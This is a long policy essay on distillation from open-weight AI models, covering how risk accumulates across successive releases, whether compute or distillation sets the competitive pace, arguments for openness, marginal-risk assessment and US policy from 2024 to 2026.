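| B | 17 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 25 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 34 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 42 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum | | 42 | 21 | 21 |

If each developer compares its model with the one before, every release adds 8 or 9 points and passes. Against a pre-AI baseline, only A would pass, since B takes the total to 17. The problem can be seen by adding up the increases in the five assessments, which total 42, but no developer is responsible for doing so.

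Now suppose that each developer leaves out whatever anyone could already get by training on the previous model. The assessments then record 8, 4, 3, 3 and 3 points, for a total of 21. The other 21 points appear in no assessment, and the releases seem to be getting safer while the total risk rises.

The result would change if each teacher's total included what it adds to the next model. A would then have 13 points, its own 8 plus the 5 it contributed to B, and would exceed the limit. But A's developer would have had to forecast those 5 points before anyone had trained on A.

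In the example, risk accumulates by addition. For it to compound, each gain would have to make the next one larger, which might happen if better models also helped developers do better research. If A added 8 points and each later model added 10% more than the one before, the fourth would add 10.6 points and fail. So a limit on each release would eventually catch compounding growth, but never steady growth. Developers could still stay under the limit by publishing more often in smaller steps, as Krueger points out.

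Established risk management allows developers to consider a model's students. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an opening stage in which an organisation sets the boundaries of the system it is assessing and considers the wider context, including downstream uses. Training another model is plainly a downstream use, but a developer would have trouble tracking that use in practice. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), open models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across national borders, and researchers struggle to track where they go.

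The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) comes closest to the claim about distillation. It argues that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm a model might cause downstream, and uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example. However, the harms it discusses come from jailbreaks and from fine-tuning that weakens R1's protections, not from new models trained on R1's text.

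### What has to be true

The table depends on several disputed assumptions, including that developers widely use open models as teachers. If C's developer had relied only on its own data, B would have contributed nothing to C, however good a teacher it was.

The gains must also carry over from one generation to the next. B raises the total only because it is more capable than A, and a student that only approached its teacher would not raise it. DeepSeek's six students all fell short of R1. For B to surpass A, its developer has to add something, such as a stronger base model or further reinforcement learning. A's contribution may also fade. If each generation keeps half of the advantage it inherits, the 5 points that B gained from A shrink to 2.5 in C, 1.25 in D and about 0.6 in E.

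The abilities that spread also have to matter for safety. Thousands of models like R1's smallest student, which was good at contest mathematics but weak at science, would probably not make the world much more dangerous, but models that had learned to plan cyberattacks or troubleshoot work with pathogens would. An ability to do AI research could speed up the development of the other abilities.

Finally, the gains must depend on the particular model that someone released. This condition is the hardest to meet.

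### Would another teacher have done as well?

B reached a risk level of 17 with A as its teacher and would have reached only 12 with no teacher. Suppose that if A's developer had kept A private, B's developer could have used another open model, A2, and brought B to 16. A then contributed one point to B's risk level, not five. If A2 was just as good as A but came out two months later, A's only effect was to let B's developer start up to two months sooner. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states the general principle that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible.

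A comment on *marginal risk is bs* shows how strong this effect can be, using an extreme scenario. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. In a footnote, *marginal risk is bs* accepts that its original argument overestimated marginal risk for this reason. The commenter noted that the calculation leaves out possible coordination between the developers.

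Some evidence suggests that open models have close substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites tests of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. An updated R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 performed about as well as OpenAI's model. But similar test scores do not guarantee that models are equally good teachers. In the OpenThoughts experiments, R1 beat QwQ-32B on several tests, yet students trained on QwQ's mathematics traces did better than those trained on R1's.

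R1 had weaker competition when it came out. The main open alternative, QwQ-32B-Preview, was much worse at mathematics, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. The full QwQ-32B followed in March 2025. Judging by the OpenThoughts results, R1's lead as an open teacher of mathematics may have lasted only about six weeks. That figure would understate R1's influence if Alibaba learned from R1 while building QwQ-32B.

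This history also shows that an assessment can compare a model with the wrong substitutes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive scrutiny for open models that exceed the closed frontier. R1 roughly matched o1, so it would not clearly have qualified. But while o1 was a good substitute for R1 for someone who wanted answers to mathematics problems, it was a poor one for someone who wanted reasoning traces to train on. An assessment of what a model adds as a teacher needs to compare it with other models that developers can distill.

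The objection has a problem even where a good substitute exists, because A's developer can point to A2, A2's developer can point to A, and both can conclude that publishing makes no difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a similar concern that, if the baseline counts competitors' expected models, each company might behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) offers a legal analogy. A worker develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can correctly argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. The analogy is limited because the mine owners all failed in a recognised duty, whereas publishing a model has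 benefits and may break no rule. But it does show that parties can be responsible for a harm even when none of them could have prevented it alone.

The substitute-teacher objection is therefore a good answer for one developer deciding whether to publish in a crowded field. It works less well for a government or a group of developers setting common rules, because a common rule could restrict both A and its substitute, A2. Whether anyone could make such a rule depends on where the substitutes come from. In early 2025 the leading open reasoning models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the Chinese government could have restricted both. By August, with gpt-oss-120b available, the United States would have had to act too.

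## The view that distillation helps followers catch up but compute sets the pace

In the invented example of models A to E, half of the total increase in risk came from training on earlier models' text. Several people who study or build language models doubt that distillation adds that much in reality. They accept that it brings developers with few chips closer to the leaders, but think compute largely determines how fast the frontier moves and who can stay at it.

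Most of their evidence concerns Chinese companies that train on text from closed American models, because that practice has become politically disputed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

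### Three ways to make up for a tenfold gap

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, tries to estimate the effect. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer that far behind can try to catch up by inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on text from the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, so a method that halves everyone's costs would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

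Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers will invent faster than the leaders. Scarcity pushes them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has found well-known ways to save memory and make reinforcement learning more efficient. But testing ideas takes compute, and the leaders can hire more of the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions also help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. The design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

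Copying works better, but it is slow. Academics who knew only an outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came fairly close to matching it within seven months of its release. Even a developer that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving their own models. The leaders can copy too, especially from open models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them much research.

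Leaders also guard what they know. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

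Training on the leaders' outputs is the only one of the three that Epoch AI thinks clearly favours the poorer developer. It makes what it calls a weak guess that this cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the cut is between threefold and fivefold, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to between twofold and a little over threefold.

### What the estimate rests on

Epoch AI looked first at DeepSeek's Qwen students. Judged by their mathematics scores, distillation saved multiple orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, but judged by GPQA Diamond it saved only several-fold. Such a wide difference suggests that results on single tests are a poor guide to overall ability. (A footnote in the essay says these students learned from R1's full probabilities. In fact DeepSeek trained them on text, so the result applies to any developer that can collect traces.)

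Epoch AI relies on two cases for broader ability. Olmo 3, a fully open model that Lambert helped build, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. At a fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so this looks like a sixfold reduction in compute. Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper bound on distillation's effect, because distillation was only one part of the recipe. The token count also leaves out the resources used to make the data. According to Interconnects, the Olmo team used millions of GPU hours on a supercomputer and cloud credits for synthetic data.

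The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, judging by their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But reducing parameters is different from reducing tokens, and the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

Epoch AI cautions that small students lose more of the teacher's ability, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad skills. It adds that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and that leading companies could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers. That restriction would not affect open-weight teachers that have already been released.

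R1 roughly matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which might seem to contradict the view that compute sets the pace. R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. But R1 came out months later, and reasoning models were an unusually large advance in efficiency, which Epoch AI treats as an exception. OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, also made that advance first.

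A developer who distills from a closed model is partly using someone else's chips. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and points out that getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. MiniMax and Moonshot may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude this way, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A developer who downloads an open model has to supply or rent the chips to generate the text, unless another developer has already published suitable traces. Using an open model therefore saves less compute at this step, but it removes the risk of being cut off.

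### Why reinforcement learning limits the effect

In August 2026, Lambert gave a different reason for thinking the effect is limited, in reply to technology analyst Ben Thompson. Thompson had written that distillation was happening during reinforcement learning and was becoming more important. Lambert thinks it mostly happens earlier, in mid-training and fine-tuning, and that the developer must then run extensive reinforcement learning on the student model's own attempts.

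Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and they have to come from the model that is being trained. A developer therefore can't replace them with answers bought from another model, such as Anthropic's Claude. Fine-tuning supplied much more of the improvement over the base model before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that as fine-tuning's share shrinks, good traces to fine-tune on become less valuable. Multi-teacher distillation makes it even harder to work out how much each training stage contributes, because developers now apply it after fine-tuning.

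Lambert also thinks that access to the strongest closed models matters less than people assume. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too early for Anthropic's Fable 5 to have been much use as a teacher. The best teacher is often not the strongest model, and open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. On this view, distillation matters less overall than it did, but open models may supply a growing share of it.

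Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that people had "oversold" distillation from frontier models. Millidge grants that another model's traces are an excellent starting point, and says Zyphra uses them too, but considers them a cheap substitute for reasoning written by human experts. American companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge argues that China has plenty of experts who could do the same, so losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs without stopping them.

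Millidge, like Lambert, attributes the large jumps in ability to reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The hard parts are building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, reducing errors in the checker, and keeping the training data close to what the current model would write. Another company's traces solve none of these problems. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning without any traces to start from.

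Some figures from Anthropic fit this account. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared models' pretraining loss with their overall ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心 (Machine Heart), gives the values. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. So post-training can add more ability than a considerably better base model does. The figures don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of fine-tuning on a company's own synthetic data, however, so they only partly support Lambert and Millidge.

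Some results already described also count against Lambert and Millidge's view. DeepSeek's distilled 32B student beat the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and on-policy distillation improved a Qwen3 student more than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the GPU hours. Distillation can replace a great deal of reinforcement learning when a small model has a good teacher. Their argument is stronger for models near the frontier, where a developer may have no better teacher.

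### A saving repeated at each generation

Followers can repeat a fourfold reduction in the compute they need with every new teacher. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both quadruple their compute every year, which is about how fast Anthropic's compute spending has grown, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If compute were all that mattered, the follower would be log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years behind, or about 20 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold, and the follower is log 2.5 / log 4 = 0.66 years behind, or about 8 months.

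Distillation has brought the follower forward by a year. In the next generation, the follower learns from a newer teacher and again ends up 8 months behind, so the saving repeats but doesn't grow. The savings would multiply to sixteenfold and then sixty-fourfold only if the follower kept the whole benefit of the old teacher on top of the benefit of the new one. That seems unlikely, since the new teacher can do nearly everything the old one could.

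So in this example the leader's compute still sets the pace despite the repeated saving, and the follower's progress comes to depend on the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that this dependence is a reason to slow American companies down, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil from. But a year still matters for misuse, because dangerous abilities would reach many more developers that much sooner, perhaps before anyone had prepared defences.

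The calculation also assumes that the lag stays constant. Epoch AI estimates that open models have recently lagged by about four months, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that their catch-up time has halved with each generation. A shrinking lag would need a further explanation, such as faster copying.

A constant lag could also end if the leaders slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap would change in that case. They focus on distillation because it plausibly has a significant influence and is relatively easy to restrict. In the example, if the leader stopped entirely and the follower's compute kept growing, the follower would catch up in 8 months, or somewhat more because it gains little from distilling a model that is only slightly better. After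 that, it would have to rely on its own research to advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that catching up cheaply makes it easier to overtake the leaders later, because the follower has more left to spend on new ideas.

### More developers reach the productive stage

Millidge concedes that reinforcement learning needs "some initial traction", meaning that the model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. If a model solves a problem in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 0.6% chance of containing a correct answer, so the model learns nothing from nearly every batch. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 47%.

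For a problem like this, the traces cut the compute needed at the start of reinforcement learning by a factor of a hundred, far more than Epoch AI's overall estimate. The advantage shrinks once the model often succeeds. A developer without a teacher model can also start with easier problems, or repeatedly fine-tune the model on its own best answers, which Millidge says works but wastes some compute.

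This weakens the claim that compute decides who can take part. A developer that could never have afforded the failed attempts may be able to afford the reinforcement learning that follows them, and R1's entire post-training cost only $294,000. It does less to weaken the claim that compute sets the pace. Each new entrant still has to improve its model with its own chips, and developers a few months behind don't advance the frontier unless some find methods the leaders lack. Reuters reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used about 5,000 of o1's answers to make training data for a Qwen model in 2024, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

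### If algorithms matter more than large training runs

The most direct challenge to this view comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run.

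A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million GPU hours and costs roughly $140 million at the chip speed and price used earlier for R1's students. Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably went on serving customers, but the final training run of a frontier model is clearly a small part of the company's costs. Many developers could pay for one such run if they knew how to use it.

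A user on the forum LessWrong worried that rules based on monitoring large clusters of chips would miss developers working at this scale. Replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute, and guessed that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

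progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labour and a tenth of the research compute, a follower would progress at about 35% (10^−0.45) of the leader's speed. The exponents are assumptions, but they show how Kaplan's two statements can both be true. Compute may set the pace by making possible the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even if no single training run is especially large.

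Distillation gives a follower some of the abilities those experiments produced, but not the algorithms, which the follower still has to discover or copy to make its next model. Compute could soon matter more, because AI systems running on it now do some of the research. In April, Epoch AI considered this help "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and warned that it could widen the gap later. By November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's assessment as evidence that AI had already at least doubled Anthropic's pace of progress.

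Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. Parrack thinks China could erase a lead of a few months almost overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and algorithms. The United States would still have its advantage in compute, which Parrack puts at about nine to one.

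## The view that spreading capability is the benefit of openness

Advocates of open weights count it as a success if distillation can bring a developer with few chips to within months of the leaders. They want universities, small companies and public bodies to have capable models, and training on a published model is one of the cheapest ways to make one. In the October 2026 lecture, Lambert lists several kinds of supporter. Some have money at stake, some want scientific progress, some distrust any small group with exclusive control of powerful AI, and some hold the free-software movement's older belief that people should control the computing they use. Lambert supports openness mostly for scientific reasons, arguing that it makes AI safer and more innovative in the long run and that the United States is losing its hold on the research community by working in secret.

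### Research on a small budget

Pretraining costs too much for most would-be developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues calculate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. Fine-tuning a 32B student model on R1's traces costs about $2,200 at $2 a GPU hour.

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes how R1 turned reasoning into "an engineering asset that could be downloaded, distilled, and fine-tuned". Distillation became routine work for companies that had relied on closed models. Many Chinese companies also began publishing weights. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face's site in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025. The timing suggests that R1 encouraged these companies, though they also faced similar chip shortages and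 competitive pressure. Hugging Face's business benefits from open releases.

Some research is impossible without a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues give work on AI security, safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples. Closed providers also regularly retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Anyone who doubts the OpenThoughts results can download the same teacher models and repeat the experiment.

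Kapoor and colleagues qualify these claims. Without the training data, researchers can't check whether a model had already seen the test problems, which would inflate its scores. Developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, so they lose feedback that closed providers use to improve. When the paper came out, nobody had properly measured the economic benefits.

Open teachers such as R1 also give developers a lawful alternative to GPT's outputs, which OpenAI bars its customers from using to build competing models. Closed models are also getting harder to distil. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which makes reasoning harder to extract. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an industry letter of 24 July from 25 organisations,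 defends distillation as a widely used technique and asks legislators to treat unlawful extraction from closed models as a separate problem.

The two may be difficult to separate. If Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs without permission, as American officials allege, then a researcher who trains on those developers' open models is indirectly using some of Claude's abilities. The researcher has broken no agreement with Anthropic, but the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates fear this approach could in effect restrict open models, including those built independently.

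### Scrutiny and concentrated power

Outsiders can examine an open model without its developer's permission. The signatories of the Nvidia letter argue that closed models can be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that more people testing a model will find more of its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues more cautiously note that publishing weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Weights also reveal little about where a model came from, since a student's weights, for instance, don't come with a record of its teacher.

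A closed developer decides alone what its model will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues think more people should have a say, because so many people now get information and communicate through these models. With open weights, others can change the model's behaviour, and a developer that trains its own student model can choose which of the teacher's answers to keep. Having more developers also increases competition, but it does little to reduce concentration among chipmakers, whose chips student models still need.

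Distillation could also make models more alike. Kapoor and colleagues worry about monoculture, in which many products depend on one model and share its faults, but they expect customisation to reduce it. However, students from different makers can all learn from the same teacher. The people who benefit also don't have to share in return. Lambert describes copyleft, a free-software rule under which modified versions of a program must stay free. R1's MIT licence has no such rule, so a company can train a student on R1's text and keep the student closed.

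### Judging the added risk

Advocates don't deny that openness has risks. Kapoor and colleagues propose that anyone who claims open models make some kind of misuse worse should work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
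5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier studies they checked against these steps were incomplete. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use open models too, and there was no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully. They rated the added risk as considerable for sexual images altered to show real people without their consent, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict specific individuals, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and many of the models ran on a laptop or phone.

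The first rating was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Kapoor and colleagues would want a separate analysis of building exploits, because it goes beyond finding flaws, but the 2024 rating is no longer reliable for either task.

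### The method applied to a teacher

Both of those cases concern people who use a model or a fine-tuned copy of it, but an assessor could apply the same steps to a model's role as a teacher. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model, T, that is good at exploiting software flaws. The threat is that a criminal group will train a small student on T's traces and run it cheaply against thousands of targets. The group can already use ordinary hacking tools or train a student on an older open model. Existing defences include software updates and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws.

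The developer could measure the added risk by training two copies of the same small model, one on T's traces and one on the older model's, and then testing both copies, T and the older model on the same hacking tasks. The results in this table are invented.

| Model the attacker runs | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Successes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older open model | 35% | $1.00 | 0.35 |
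| T | 40% | $1.00 | 0.40 |
| Student of the older model | 20% | $0.05 | 4.0 |
| Student of T | 28% | $0.05 | 5.6 |

An attacker who runs T directly gets 14% more successes per dollar than with the older model. But an attacker who uses T's student gets 40% more than with the older model's student, and 14 times as many as with T itself. A developer that tested only T would find the 14% increase and miss that attacking with the student is cheaper.

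Software companies could respond by training the same student and searching their own code first, which would protect customers who install the fixes in time. The main uncertainty is the training recipe. The choice of questions alone made a large difference in the OpenThoughts experiments, so a developer that tried one recipe could badly underestimate what someone else would achieve later. But training a few students costs thousands of dollars, which a company that can build T can easily afford.

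### US policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published it in July 2024. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) emphasised that open weights make AI available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

The chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring, mainly because of uncertainty, and advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence while keeping the option of restricting some classes of model later. In passages quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency said that current evidence was a poor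 basis for predicting what open models would be able to do, and that even with a perfect forecast of their performance, the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify.

In the chapter *Background*, NTIA defined marginal risk as only risk that is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and greater than the risk from weights already released. The agency recognised that proof that a restriction was justified might arrive too late, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released.

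The federal government still doesn't ban the publication of weights. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). But three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the resulting vetting scheme exempts open-weight models. Xinhua (2026, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*) adds that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jump. The White House had not published the scheme by mid-October, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) found it unclear which models the scheme covers.

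Congress has focused on Chinese open models, and so far mostly on competing with them. In September legislators advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The first recommendation in the House committees' joint report, published in November, is "Build the American Alternative". The two committee chairmen want the government to give American open-model developers access to national computing resources and to buy their products, 何 (2026) reports in *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張*. The administration is also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged legislators to preserve access to open models because they lower costs across industries, Dille (2026) reports in *Trade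 group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### Who benefits and who is harmed

The people who gain from an open model are often not the people it endangers. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, another signatory of the letter, rents out computing power. Lambert notes that large companies like to "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of whatever customers need alongside the company's own product. People whose faces appear in faked sexual images don't share in these companies' profits. Customers of South Korea's largest banks had no say in whether DeepSeek published its weights, but in September and October 2026 an attacker breached several of those banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

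Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle this. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

Defenders of openness reply that closed models also impose risks on people who had no say, and that potential victims need capable models to protect themselves. A bank, for example, can use an open model to look for weaknesses in its own systems without sending confidential data outside the bank. This is a good answer for software, where the same skill finds a flaw and helps to fix it, but capable models do little to protect people who appear in faked images.

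This argument may also fail in biology. Anthropic warned in July 2026 that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against a pandemic takes years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models and was the most prominent company not to sign the Nvidia letter, which Google and OpenAI eventually signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denies the company wants to shield itself from competition. Anthropic proposes requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

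### When releases change the comparison

The other criticism is that a baseline of existing models rises with every release. If five releases in a row each brought the same 40% gain as T's student, an attacker would get more than five times as many successes per dollar (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4).

This is a bigger problem for NTIA's definition than for Kapoor and colleagues' method. NTIA compares future models with weights already released, while Kapoor and colleagues ask what the risk would be without open models, so their total includes the effects of successive releases. They also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. But a developer can't tell from a total for all open models whether to publish the next one, and the total can still look small if closed models have become just as dangerous.

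NTIA recognized part of the difficulty when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. The monitoring it proposed could also have made someone responsible for adding up the increases. Some monitoring does take place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified Zhipu's model as the open-weight model most capable at hacking, but it did so only after the model's release.

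Defenders also argue that comparing a new model with existing ones is realistic, because attackers have the existing ones. If a government blocked T, the older model would still be on thousands of computers, and developers abroad would keep publishing. Blocking only American models could increase dependence on Chinese ones. Deep Cogito's v2.1, which Hugging Face calls the leading American open-weight model of November 2025, was already a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.

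Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to two of the company's closed models, including Fable 5. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. The Next Web noted that this resembled the open-weights letter's argument that restricting one category of model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules.

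The argument is convincing for abilities that existing open models already have or can teach. It is weaker for a model that would clearly be the best open teacher of something dangerous, since substitutes might take months to appear and defenders could use that time. NTIA also said that restrictions work best on models nobody has released yet.

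## How far the outputs of open models have spread

The argument that capability compounds depends on developers often using open models as teachers. Nobody keeps a register of who trained on what, so researchers rely on developers' descriptions of their datasets and on stylistic habits that student models pick up from their teachers. Both kinds of evidence suggest that training on open models' text is common, at least among developers who publish their work, but neither measures how much ability the text passed on.

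Download and derivative counts are easier to find, but they don't measure how far a model's outputs have spread. A download count includes people who fetched a model's files and never used them. A derivative count covers models that started from its weights. Cursor's Composer 2.5 counts as a derivative of Kimi K2.5 because it started from Kimi's weights, whether or not Cursor also trained it on Kimi's outputs. DeepSeek's 32B student model learned from R1's traces but started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so it would count as a derivative of Qwen instead of R1. One person can also download R1 once and publish a million of its traces, and thousands of others can train on those without downloading R1.

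### Datasets built from other datasets

The broadest map of this reuse is *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The team, based mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chose 83 influential text datasets by their citations and their downloads and likes on Hugging Face, then used AI agents to trace each one's sources. One agent read a dataset's description page and located related papers, code repositories and blog posts. Others read those documents and recorded each source dataset, how the makers had used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. Another agent merged different names for the same dataset. The system discarded links in which the source was newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and people reviewed doubtful links. The agents repeated the search for every source they found, stopping at datasets that had no known sources or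 were released before 2020.

The resulting graph has 430 datasets joined by 971 links. In the table, average depth is roughly how many steps back a dataset's ancestry goes.

| Subject | Datasets | Average depth | Share with no further source to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% |
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% |

(The rows add up to 526, so some datasets evidently count under more than one subject.)

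Reuse has also grown in mathematics. Dataset makers released 18 mathematics datasets with identifiable sources in 2024 and 33 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of new general datasets with no further source to trace fell from 41 to 5.

R1's outputs have spread through datasets that reuse one another. Hugging Face published R1's traces as OpenR1-Math-220k, and another group included that whole set in Light-R1-SFTData. A third dataset, Fast-Math-R1-SFT, draws on both. Its developers apparently didn't notice the overlap, and exact duplicates make up 5.3% of the dataset. They make up 46% of open-instruct-v1, an older general dataset. A developer who trains a model on Fast-Math-R1-SFT is distilling R1, using outputs that someone else generated and others repackaged.

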